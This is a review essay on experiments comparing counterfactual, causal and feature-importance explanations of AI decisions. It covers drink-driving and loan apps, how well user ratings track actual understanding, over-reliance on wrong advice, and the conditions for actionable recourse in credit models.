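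The type of feature affected accuracy more than the wording did. People were more accurate with gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values, than with the numerical features (units, weight and drinking time). Their accuracy improved between training and test only on the two-valued features. This improvement did not depend on which sentences they had read, so it probably came from practice with feedback.

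Warren and colleagues suspect that having more different values makes a feature harder to understand. The materials contained 60 different drinking times, 36 weights and 4 amounts of alcohol, and accuracy fell as the number of values rose. They suggest that a customer may understand a credit score that has to go "from bad to good" more easily than one that has to rise from 3.4 to 4.6. But a customer who learns only that their score must become "good" doesn't know how far it has to rise.

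### What the because-sentence lacked

The counterfactual about Sarah contains more information than the because-sentence. Participants could already see in a table that she had drunk 4 units, so the because-sentence only identified which feature to look at. The counterfactual also showed that 3 units would have put her under the limit. Warren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that it may explain the low ratings for causal explanations.

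A fairer factual explanation for comparison would be "Sarah is over the limit because she drank 4 units, and the most she could drink is 3." Nobody in the study read a sentence like this, so the higher ratings might reflect a preference for counterfactuals or simply for more information.

Warren and colleagues' data allow a partial check of whether counterfactuals help because they give readers an extra value. If so, their advantage should be bigger for units, weight and drinking time than for stomach fullness and gender, where the counterfactual adds almost nothing. Anyone who reads that a man is over the limit because his stomach was empty already knows that the only alternative is a full one. Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of the explanation depended on the feature. A study of this size could easily miss such a pattern, but the result doesn't support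 the idea that the extra figures helped readers.

The counterfactuals may have been of limited use because each gave participants only one point across the boundary, a weakness that White and d'Avila Garcez criticise. Three units was the most that Sarah could drink because she weighed 64 kg, had eaten, and had been drinking for 90 minutes, and a heavier man would have a different limit. Participants had to combine dozens of such points in their heads. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, which also tested feature importance scores, found that counterfactuals giving an interval beat no explanation, but those giving a single point did not.

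An interval like those in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) covers a range of values, so readers have less to work out for themselves.

### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments, with 731 people in all, that used SafeLimit again but removed the figures from the explanations, leaving only a direction. Participants read that someone was under the limit because she drank few units, or that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. Celar and Byrne also invented an unfamiliar version, ChemSafe, which decided whether a chemical was safe to handle. It used the same cases and logic but with technical labels. Body weight, for instance, became an "occupational exposure limit".

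In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 explained decisions and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals clearly more helpful than because-sentences, but the wording made no difference to their predictions or to how confident they were in them. Familiarity had a much larger effect on their predictions, which were correct 66 per cent of the time for SafeLimit and 56 per cent for ChemSafe. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

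Even without figures, the two wordings didn't match perfectly. Because-sentences used "many" and "few", while counterfactuals used "more" and "fewer". Five units could count as many for one drinker and few for another, which might confuse someone trying to learn the app's rules. "If she had drunk fewer" avoids this problem, and a because-sentence could too, by saying that she drank too many.

In the second experiment, 173 participants instead imagined that the details in each new case were their own and decided whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app. This time, people who had read counterfactuals were more accurate than people who had read because-sentences. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that the wording can improve what people do as well as how they feel.

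But the counterfactual group was more accurate only when the app would have called the new case safe, by about 15 percentage points. The causal group was more accurate, by about 8 points, when the app would have called it unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation helps most when it mentions the bad outcome. Causal explanations do this after a bad result ("over the limit because"), and counterfactual ones do it after a good result ("would have been over the limit if").

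If they are right, this counts against counterfactuals in the setting where people most often recommend them. Applicants usually want recourse after a refusal, which is a bad outcome. By their reasoning, a lender should write "we refused because", since "we would have approved if" mentions only the good outcome.

However, their interpretation is open to doubt. Every participant had read explanations of both good and bad outcomes in the first part, and the new cases came with no explanation, so the results are split by the kind of new case, not the kind of explanation. A wrong answer in an unsafe case means choosing to drive or to handle the chemical. The counterfactual group therefore chose to go ahead more often in both kinds of case, by about 15 points when it was safe and about 8 when it was not.

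Counterfactuals may have produced part of this result by making people bolder. Participants as a whole were too cautious and did much better on the unsafe cases than on the safe ones, so a slightly less cautious group could agree with the app more often without understanding it any better. The counterfactual group's willingness did rise more for safe cases than for unsafe ones, which suggests that they got somewhat better at telling the two apart. But they also made more wrong decisions on unsafe cases, which matters to anyone deciding whether to drive home.

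Celar and Byrne also excluded 49 people who held strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink, because such people might give the same answer to every case. The result therefore applies to a less cautious group than the public. The questions about these views were asked at the end, after participants had read the explanations.

### When the app is wrong

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision the app made and every explanation to match. A participant might read that someone was under the limit because he had drunk on an empty stomach. In one experiment, 184 people predicted the app's decisions, and in the other, 186 people made their own decisions.

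People no longer preferred counterfactuals, rating the two wordings about equally helpful, and they agreed with the app equally often after reading either. On the familiar topic, alcohol, they agreed with it only 42 per cent of the time when predicting and 43 per cent when deciding for themselves. Both figures are below chance, evidently because people relied on what they already knew. On chemicals, where they had no such knowledge, agreement was close to chance, at 52 and 53 per cent.

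Neither wording made people more likely to go along with a faulty app. The experiments were an extreme test, though, because the app was always wrong. A lender's model that is right nine times out of ten would give applicants much less reason to be suspicious. Many applicants also understand credit scoring about as poorly as these participants understood chemical safety, so they may not notice an implausible explanation.

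In a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, Dai (2025) reports more direct evidence that a counterfactual can change people's minds. In five of the thesis's 13 experiments, people chose between a safe option and a gamble. In this well-known kind of choice, what most people choose depends strongly on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses. Few people switched to the less usual option when an AI system proposed it, and fewer than when a human expert did. People did switch when the AI's proposal came with a counterfactual explanation.

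Dai takes this as support for the theory that counterfactuals make people consider alternatives, but it is also a finding about reliance. Such choices usually have no right answer, so a switch shows that the explanation was persuasive but not that it helped anyone decide better. The effect would be harmful if counterfactuals also made people more willing to follow an AI's bad suggestions.

### Better cases, worse cases and the future

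Counterfactuals can also describe either a better outcome or a worse one. For example, a refused applicant hears what would have led to approval, while an approved one could hear what would have led to refusal. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) tested both kinds in a game with 161 people. In each of 12 rounds, players tried to make a pack of aliens grow by feeding it up to six leaves from each of five plants. They did not know that growth depended on one plant, and only when they chose the right amount of another.

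After every second round, one group saw a similar choice that would have given a better result, another saw one that would have given a worse result, and a third saw one of each. A control group saw only its own past choices. The group that saw better choices outperformed the control group from the fourth round on and had the best results of all four groups by the end. Seeing one of each also helped, but later and by a smaller amount. The group that saw only worse choices did no better than the control group.

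Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to the fit between the explanation and the task, since players wanted to improve and the better cases showed them how. But players may also have copied the better cases, which would give them a slightly better result next time even if they had no idea which plants mattered. When asked afterwards to identify those plants, players who had seen better cases gave 6.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.2 for those who had seen worse cases, but they did no better than the control group, which scored 6.7. The control figure may be too high, because many people in that group answered "I do not know" and Kuhl and colleagues left those answers out.

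For someone who wants a loan, copying may be good enough. The game therefore supports using better-case counterfactuals to guide action, but it gives no reason to prefer them to factual explanations, because no group received factual ones. A player who read "your pack grew slowly because you chose too few of plant 2" might have done just as well.

Kuhl and colleagues note that their result appears to conflict with Celar and Byrne's suggestion that mentioning a worse outcome helps. The tasks were different, since Celar and Byrne's involved avoiding danger on the road and Kuhl and colleagues' involved making a pack of aliens grow. Kuhl and colleagues also point out that bad feeding choices had few consequences for players, so the worse cases may not have caused enough regret to motivate them.

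A lender could also put its advice in the future tense, replacing "If you had earned $55,000, we would have approved" with "If you earn $55,000, we will approve." Psychologists call the second form prefactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022), Dai reports two experiments that compared the forms in a simulated app about grass growth for dairy farmers. Both forms helped people understand the app equally well, and people were equally satisfied with them. The choice of tense may matter more to the lender, because the prefactual form sounds like a promise.

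These experiments also measured understanding with a prediction task, in which participants inferred the outcome from its causes, and a diagnosis task, in which they inferred a cause from the outcome. Accuracy differed between the two tasks, so a study that measures only prediction could miss part of what people have learned. A refused applicant needs both to diagnose what went wrong and to predict whether a second application would succeed.

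### Whose cases these were

Warren and colleagues selected drinkers by taking a random case and changing one feature step by step until the app's decision reversed. If no such change reversed it, they discarded the case and drew another. Every case they kept therefore had a simple counterfactual. This excluded cases like the applicant with a low income and a bankruptcy, where changing a single feature is not enough. A factual explanation would have been easy to write for those cases, so the selection favoured counterfactuals.

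Celar and Byrne used only cases close to the limit, with a blood alcohol content between 0.06 and 0.09 per cent when the limit was 0.08. Someone who knows only that more alcohol is worse would find these cases hard to judge, which helps explain why accuracy was so low in every group. When all groups are close to guessing, the wording can make little difference. Counterfactuals for people far from the limit would have to describe much larger changes, and the experiments don't show how readers would respond to those.

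The participants also had little reason to care. Warren and colleagues paid £2.61 for about half an hour, and Celar and Byrne paid £1.50 for about 15 minutes. Kuhl and colleagues offered an extra £1 to the three best players in each group. Even in Celar and Byrne's second experiment, people only imagined deciding whether to drive. Someone who needs a loan might read an explanation worded with "because" much more carefully and work out its implications without help.

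Participants also read between 16 and 40 explanations in a row about other people, then had to predict new cases. A loan officer who works with the same system every day is in a similar position, but a refused applicant usually receives one explanation, about their own case, and needs to know what to do about it. These experiments mostly measured how well people learn a system's general behaviour rather than how well they use a single explanation.

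### Liking an explanation and learning from it

The clearest pattern in the Dublin experiments is that people preferred counterfactuals but did not predict the app's output any better with them. Van der Waa and colleagues found a similar gap among individuals, whose ratings of how well they understood the insulin system were almost uncorrelated with how well they predicted its advice (r = −.007). Only the group given rules rated their understanding significantly higher than people given no explanations, and they predicted the advice no better.

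Explanations can also affect people's performance without clearly affecting their ratings. Kuhl and colleagues found large differences in how well players did but no significant differences in how they rated the feedback. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust. Ratings therefore measure something other than what people have learned, not just an inflated version of it.

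They may measure, among other things, whether people welcome the explanation. In six other experiments, Dai asked people to choose between competing explanations, such as a treatable and an untreatable disease as the cause of the same symptoms. People preferred the explanation that gave them some control, although being treatable doesn't make a disease more likely to be the cause. They preferred simple explanations even more strongly. A counterfactual about a loan is usually short and often describes something the applicant could change, so it may appeal for both reasons, regardless of how much it reveals about the lender's model.

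Another problem is that several items in the questionnaire Warren and colleagues used rely on people's judgments of their own understanding, such as whether they understand from the explanation how the app works. People tend to overestimate how well they understand familiar mechanisms, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. An explanation that strengthens this illusion would get a high rating on those items.

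Ratings are still somewhat informative. When Celar and Byrne's app gave absurd explanations about alcohol, participants rated them as less helpful than equivalent explanations about chemicals, which they couldn't check. Confidence was less informative. With the same faulty app, people were more confident about alcohol than about chemicals, even though they predicted its decisions about alcohol less accurately. Celar and Byrne think these people were rating their knowledge of drinking and driving rather than their understanding of the app.

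## Experiments against feature importance, and ratings of quality and fairness

The Dublin experiments compared counterfactual sentences with factual "because" sentences. Much explanation software instead produces feature attributions, which developers usually show as a ranked list or bar chart and call "feature importance". A lender deciding how to explain its model may therefore have to choose between counterfactuals and a list or chart. Several groups of researchers have compared the two, mostly with people who had to make a judgement and could use a system's advice.

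### Therapists, judges and members of the public

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, set three aims for an explanation. It should improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when the model is uncertain, and lead them to trust it as much as it deserves. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. Each participant made a first guess in 32 cases, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Depending on the group, the prediction came with no explanation, the importance of each feature, each feature's contribution, similar past cases, or counterfactuals.

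The results depended heavily on how much people knew about the subject. On the less familiar forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three aims. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that Wang and Yin later found feature contributions could meet more of the aims for people with some knowledge of the subject. The early evidence therefore gave no general reason to replace a feature chart with counterfactuals.

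Lee and Chew (2023) got a result more favourable to counterfactuals in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and judged how well the survivors moved. A neural network also assessed the movements. One version of the system showed a chart of the three features with the highest SHAP values. The other gave counterfactuals, such as the shoulder and elbow readings that would have lowered the score from a full range of motion to a limited one. Every participant used both versions.

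People did better with the network's help than alone when it was right, and worse than alone when it was wrong. The table shows how far their F1 scores fell. F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Fall in F1 score after wrong advice | With important features | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Laypeople | 18.0 | 14.0 |

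Counterfactuals reduced the harm from wrong advice but did not eliminate it. Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals cut over-reliance on such advice by 21 per cent. Participants also trusted the system less with counterfactuals, rating their trust at 45 out of 100 instead of 74. The lower rating was closer to the accuracy of the network, which was right in only three of the eight cases.

With 17 participants, these figures are rough. The advice was also wrong five times out of eight, so anything that made people warier would have helped them. And Lee and Chew's illustration of the system shows the counterfactuals beside the feature chart, so they may have measured the benefit of adding counterfactuals to the chart rather than replacing the chart with them.

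The drop in trust contrasts with the result for SafeLimit, the drink-driving app, which people trusted more after reading counterfactuals than after because-sentences. A counterfactual may lower an expert's trust when it shows that a small change would have had a large effect. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports such a reaction from a judge discussing counterfactuals for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommends how strictly to treat defendants awaiting trial. The judge said that if changing one factor moved the recommendation by several steps, they would ask why the tool was so sensitive and would probably change the conditions of release.

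The same judge would not generally use counterfactuals to disregard a risk factor, but might make an exception for a defendant who had been through treatment, in a hearing where lawyers could supply more of the person's background. The paper's title quotes a blunter objection. A refused applicant may treat "if you had no late payments" as a goal, but a judge who hears what the tool would have recommended for someone with a cleaner record is hearing about a person who isn't in court. These interview answers show how a judge may reason, not how often counterfactuals change judges' decisions.

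### Right and wrong advice about loans

Cau and Spano ran a larger test, in which 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. One group worked without AI. The other five saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its 83 per cent accuracy in earlier testing. Four of these groups also saw an explanation, which was three similar applicants, a bar chart of SHAP values, an IF-THEN rule or three counterfactuals. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI would be right on only five of the eight applications.

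Cau and Spano had predicted that the bar chart would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the data didn't support this. Counterfactuals came closest to a clear benefit, with the odds of a correct decision about 1.5 times as high. The p-value of .0149 still missed the .01 threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses, and no two groups differed significantly when compared directly.

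A follow-up analysis separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. Cau and Spano take this to mean that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the advice is correct.

A simpler interpretation is that the whole benefit came from cases in which the AI was wrong. In a model of this kind, the effect for cases with correct advice is normally the sum of the two numbers, which is 0.03, or almost nothing. This would fit Lee and Chew's finding that counterfactuals help people resist bad advice, but the result is exploratory and comes from eight applications, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

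*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with computer agents, also reports benefits from counterfactuals. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, counterfactuals in that study improved people's performance but not their trust in the agent.

### House prices with one value or a range

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* compares four conditions in one experiment: no explanation, feature importance, a single counterfactual, and a counterfactual that gives a range. The 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. An AI model with decent but not outstanding accuracy also predicted the prices of these houses.

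Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout. The feature importance scores were SHAP values. A single counterfactual gave the smallest change that would have lowered the model's prediction by 50,000, for example a living area of 90 square metres instead of 110. The range version gave a range for each changed feature, such as "between 85 and 95 square metres".

The experiment had three parts:

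1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. They then learned what it was.
2. In another 20 trials, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. The correct answers and the explanation came afterwards.
3. In the last 30 trials, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Half of these trials hid three of the ten features. A better total score gave participants a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

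The paper's main claim is based on the result of the first part. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much smaller each group's errors were than those of people who saw no explanation. The errors were first transformed to make them easier to analyse.

| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 0.097 | .163 |
| Single counterfactual | 0.123 | .079 |
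| Range | 0.164 | below .05 |

Only the range beat no explanation by a statistically significant margin, and the effect was small. According to the abstract, the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other types of explanation, but the paper reports no significant differences between the types. The range and the single counterfactual differ by only 0.041, a third of the gap between the single counterfactual and no explanation. The range's significant advantage over no explanation doesn't establish that it is better than the other types.

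The second part tests more directly whether people understood the model, because they had to predict its output. No explanation helped them do so. In the first part, participants could see the AI's prediction when they estimated prices, so they could have done better by staying closer to that prediction, without knowing how the model had reached it. The paper still treats their better estimates as evidence of understanding too.

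In the third part, people who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. Feature importance and single counterfactuals had no significant effect. Hiding three features led people in all groups to choose the AI most of the time, and the groups no longer differed.

Ranges may still be worth using, because a single counterfactual can give the false impression that only one exact value would work. The experiment supports giving ranges over giving nothing, but it doesn't show whether a lender should replace its feature chart with them. It also used the counterfactuals to explain house prices to people who had no house to sell. Most of the suggested changes, such as an earlier year of construction, would be useless to an owner.

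### Why more reliance can do harm

The paper describes the third result as an increase in "demonstrated trust", and whether that is good depends on how accurate the advice is. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 70 applications out of 100 correctly. If the model gets 80 right, an explanation that persuades the officer to follow it every time raises the total to 80. If the model gets only 60 right, the same explanation lowers the total to 60. An officer who can tell which advice to reject may do better than 80, while relying on the model less than an officer who always follows it.

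In the house-price experiment, participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so choosing the AI more often was generally sensible. But they chose before seeing its prediction for each house, and the researchers never varied its accuracy, so the result can't show whether ranges help people recognise a bad prediction. People who had seen ranges might have kept choosing the AI even if it had become much worse.

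The health-technology site DHInsights describes a study in which laypeople made diagnoses with an AI's help, some of them with explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, explanations improved accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than its prediction alone did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with explanations, compared with 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone.

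Other information can affect reliance as much as an explanation. In Cau and Spano's experiment, a high confidence figure more than tripled the odds that participants agreed with the AI, although some of the confident predictions were wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that showing people an AI's prediction tended to improve their decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved them further. The best predictor of people's accuracy was the AI's accuracy. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change that.

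All of these people could overrule the system, whereas the closest choice a refused applicant has is whether to accept the refusal or contest it. If the refusal is mistaken, a more convincing explanation could harm the applicant by discouraging a justified complaint.

### Which explanations people rate more highly

Many researchers leave out the decision and ask people what they think of an explanation. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, did this with 280 people and a model that classified loan applicants by credit risk. Each participant rated eight explanations of one kind:

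- because-sentences that named the most important features according to LIME, a common attribution method
- counterfactuals
- complex sentences beginning with "even if", which described changes that would have left the prediction the same

About 75 per cent of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70 per cent for each of the other two kinds. Only about 40 per cent thought the because-sentences or the counterfactuals had enough detail, while more than half thought the "even if" sentences did.

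The number of features made a larger difference. About 35 per cent of participants found an explanation with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50 per cent for two features and 60 per cent for three. Adding features also made "because" sentences easier to understand, but made little difference for counterfactuals. People therefore did not give the highest ratings to the shortest explanations, which many search methods aim for. A lender could probably improve its explanations more by naming a second feature than by changing "because" to "if".

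Cau and Spano's loan study did not find the same small advantage for counterfactuals. Its participants found them significantly harder to understand than the bar chart. The presentation may explain the difference, since Liedeker and colleagues compared sentences with sentences, while Cau and Spano showed counterfactuals as a table of three altered applications with the changed values highlighted. Counterfactuals still came closest to improving accuracy. Cau and Spano also cite a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which explanations that seemed easy to understand were both more intelligible and more misleading.

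A small study of automated buildings separated the wording of an explanation from its content. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six confusing scenes in a home or an office, such as a speaker that was playing for no obvious reason. Participants then ranked a because-sentence, a counterfactual and no explanation. At the end, they rated the two forms on a five-point scale:

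| | Because-sentences | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the language | 4.24 | 2.94 |
| Usefulness of the content | 3.53 | 3.65 |

People clearly preferred the language of the because-sentences. Some of the counterfactuals were hard to follow. For example, one set two conditions for the air conditioning to be off, and the second was that "not all windows were closed". The difference in usefulness was too small to mean much with 17 people, all recruited through the researchers' personal contacts.

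Preferences also depended on the situation. Participants favoured because-sentences when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the system was doing and could act on the suggestion. The two forms sometimes differed in content too. When the lights were at 70 per cent, the because-sentence gave the reason, which was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual described how connecting a device to the projector would have raised the lights to 100 per cent. Someone might therefore prefer the counterfactual only because they want brighter lights.

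### What a high rating consists of

A single satisfaction score doesn't show what people liked about an explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* investigates this using 30 counterfactuals that 206 people had rated for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. According to one, a 31-year-old woman who worked 20 hours a week and had left education after high school would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. The researchers removed ten unreliable participants, then modelled satisfaction as a weighted sum of the other ratings.

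Feasibility (how realistic the change seemed) and trust (the belief that the change would bring about the promised result) had the most weight. On a six-point scale, one more point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, if the other ratings stayed the same. Completeness came next, at 0.17. The seven ratings together accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust still accounted for 58 per cent.

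These percentages are high partly because the same people gave all the ratings. Someone who dislikes an explanation may mark it down on every question, and most of the qualities did rise and fall together. The model predicts one opinion from other opinions about the same explanation, so it can't show that making a counterfactual more feasible would cause people to like it more, although that seems likely. The study also included no factual explanations, so it can't show that people like counterfactuals better than factual ones.

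Such ratings can't establish whether an explanation is true. This is clearest for trust, since participants had no way to check whether a bachelor's degree would have changed the prediction. If a lender told an applicant that $50,000 would have been enough when the true figure was $55,000, the false counterfactual would look slightly more feasible and might get a higher rating than the true one.

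Ratings are still useful for finding explanations that people can't read, don't believe or would never act on. Those failures matter even when the explanation is accurate. But in the same study, people with experience of machine learning or a medical background rated explanations differently from the other participants, so a lender can't assume that its data scientists will like what its customers like.

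### Seeming fair and revealing unfairness

Researchers studying fairness can ask whether an explanation makes a decision seem fair, or whether it helps people notice that a decision is unfair. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied the second question by testing how different types of explanation help people detect unfairness in particular cases. An explanation that does well on the first question may do badly on the second, for example if it makes a biased lender's refusals seem fair.

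Once the researchers had accounted for the other ratings, fairness ratings did little to help predict satisfaction. A one-point increase in fairness was associated with an increase of only 0.017 points in satisfaction, which just missed statistical significance. But every counterfactual that people rated as unfair also got a low satisfaction rating. Fairness may therefore matter to people even though it adds little to a statistical model that already includes feasibility and trust. The 30 examples also didn't vary fairness systematically, so they were a poor test of how much it matters.

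People may also miss a bias that an explanation shows. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* cites a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which people with little awareness of gender stereotypes were more likely to trust a gender-biased system. The suggested reason is that even a biased explanation makes a system look more transparent than no explanation. These people's ratings of the system's fairness would have reflected their low awareness of stereotypes more than how fair the system was.

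A counterfactual about income leaves open whether race or gender also affected the decision. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) propose filling this gap with "alterfactual" explanations, which change irrelevant features as much as possible and show that the output stays the same. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that the loan decision would have been the same whatever their gender. This is close to giving a sufficient reason, because if the unchanged features guarantee a refusal, the applicant knows that gender could not have reversed it. But the lender could still use gender in other cases, or rely on another feature that stands in for it.

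Mertes and colleagues tested the idea on a much simpler case, a model that distinguished ankle boots from sneakers. They divided 131 people into four groups, which saw counterfactual images, alterfactual images, both or neither, and asked them to predict the model's output for eight pictures. People who saw alterfactuals, which show what doesn't matter to the model, predicted better than people who saw counterfactuals, by about half a standard deviation. People who saw both kinds of image outperformed the counterfactual group by about 0.7 standard deviations.

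The three groups that saw explanations were almost equally satisfied, with averages between 3.54 and 3.65. Again, how much people liked an explanation didn't reflect how much they learned from it, and a researcher who had collected only ratings would have missed the benefit of alterfactuals. The experiment doesn't show that alterfactuals help people detect discrimination, because the computer was classifying shoes, which doesn't affect anyone's interests.

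### Computed scores against people's ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compares seven of the computed scores that developers rely on with the opinions of 167 people, who rated 85 counterfactuals about edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Besides the number of features changed and the size of the change, the scores included:

- how close the altered case was to real cases in the data
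- whether a second model agreed with the new prediction
- how much of the total SHAP importance belonged to the changed features

People judged whether each explanation was accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and the researchers averaged the five answers into a quality rating. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven computed scores, the "trust score", correlated significantly with this rating (0.31). Despite its name, the trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to real cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. The correlations for the other six scores were between −0.1 and 0.1.

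These weak averages hide stronger patterns that differ between subjects. For mushrooms, several scores, including the number and size of the changes, correlated negatively with people's ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. The researchers conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. That interpretation depends on the direction of the rating scale, which ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). The researchers don't say whether they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the preferences would be the other way round, but they would still differ between subjects.

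Combining the scores didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model. On average, a linear model predicted ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the average rating every time. In the paper's detailed example, the best combination accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. That figure overstates how well the scores predict satisfaction, because it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

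The study was large enough to detect only strong relationships, with correlations of about 0.5 or more for each subject, so weaker ones may exist. Individual raters also disagreed considerably with one another, which limits how well any score could match their average. Every counterfactual came from the same search method and reversed the prediction. The scores might match the ratings better across methods of very different quality. For example, a score for realism would surely identify as unrealistic the grade average of −1.6 that Wachter and colleagues got from their first distance measure.

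Even so, a small correlation is a serious problem for a method that has passed no other test. Suppose a developer shows that a new method makes shorter explanations than an older one, changing two features on average instead of three. To claim that people will find them better, the developer needs evidence that people prefer shorter explanations in that setting, and the ratings for credit explanations suggest that they may want more detail. Ranking methods by several scores at once has the same problem, since adding scores did not reliably bring the predictions closer to people's opinions.

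The computed scores are still useful for what they measure. A developer needs to know whether a counterfactual reverses the prediction, and a survey cannot establish that. Even a score that matched people's ratings perfectly would not be enough for recourse, because the participants judged changes to mushrooms and to other people's health records, and none of them had to carry out a change or live with the result.

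## What makes a counterfactual actionable

A counterfactual can be true of the lender's model and still be useless to the applicant. It is actionable only if it meets four conditions. The applicant must be able to change the feature, and the change must not affect other features in ways that cancel its benefit. The effort and expense must be manageable for that particular applicant. The lender must still deliver the promised result when the applicant returns. Some researchers add a fifth condition, that the change should make the applicant a better borrower and not just improve their score.

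### The feature can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the first condition into the search for a counterfactual. For an applicant with data $x$ whom a model $f$ refuses, they solve

$$\min_{a}\; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

The action $a$ lists how much each feature changes, and $+1$ means approval. The set $A(x)$ contains the actions open to someone with data $x$, and the cost function measures how hard each one is. Wachter and colleagues looked for the nearest approved case of any kind, while this search is limited to cases the person could reach.

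For the applicant with $40,000 of income, $10,000 of debt and one late payment, the set might allow up to $30,000 more income and up to $10,000 less debt, but keep the number of late payments at one. This rules out the counterfactual in which the applicant never paid late. The set can also restrict some features to changes in one direction (people can gain a doctorate but not lose one) and others to whole numbers (such as the number of credit cards).

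The method works for linear models, which add up weighted features, as the points-based lender does. Standard optimisation software solved each case in under a tenth of a second, returning either the easiest action or a proof that no allowed action works. The method can also repeat the search with different combinations of features to list several options. One person in the credit data could have reversed a refusal by paying $790 instead of nothing in the most recent payment, or by having a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one.

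Somebody still has to write a sensible list of allowed actions. In another demonstration, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependents. One of the suggested changes for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The optimiser could select this change because the allowed actions included it and the model counted it as a step towards approval.

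Sometimes no allowed action would change the decision. Suppose the points-based lender stopped counting income above $100,000. An applicant with five late payments could then get at most 20 points for income and would lose 20 for the payments, for a total of 0 even with no debt. The lender would refuse this person until some of the late payments expired.

Ustun and colleagues found something similar in data on 30,000 credit card customers. As they tuned their model to use fewer features, its accuracy hardly changed, but some people could no longer do anything to get approved. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording recent defaults instead, so that people can recover.

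*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extends the test to other kinds of model by listing every combination of features a person could reach and running the model on each one. If none would be approved, the person has no recourse. The table shows how often this happened to refused applicants in three public credit datasets. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees.

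| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures probably understate the problem, because Kothari and colleagues included only limits that apply to everyone, such as being unable to get younger. The figures also depend heavily on how the developer trains the model. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports 53.1 per cent for an XGBoost model on the FICO data, compared with the 22.3 per cent that Kothari and colleagues found. A lender can therefore choose, among models of similar accuracy, the one that leaves the fewest people without a route to approval.

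Limits that link two features are easy to miss. For example, nobody can add two years to their account history without getting two years older. DiCE, a well-known program for generating counterfactuals, can't enforce such links. It gave impossible advice to 42.1 per cent of the people refused by the XGBoost model in the FICO data. With only the simplest limits, about 99 per cent of the people refused by logistic regression on that data seemed to have recourse, but only 77.8 per cent actually did.

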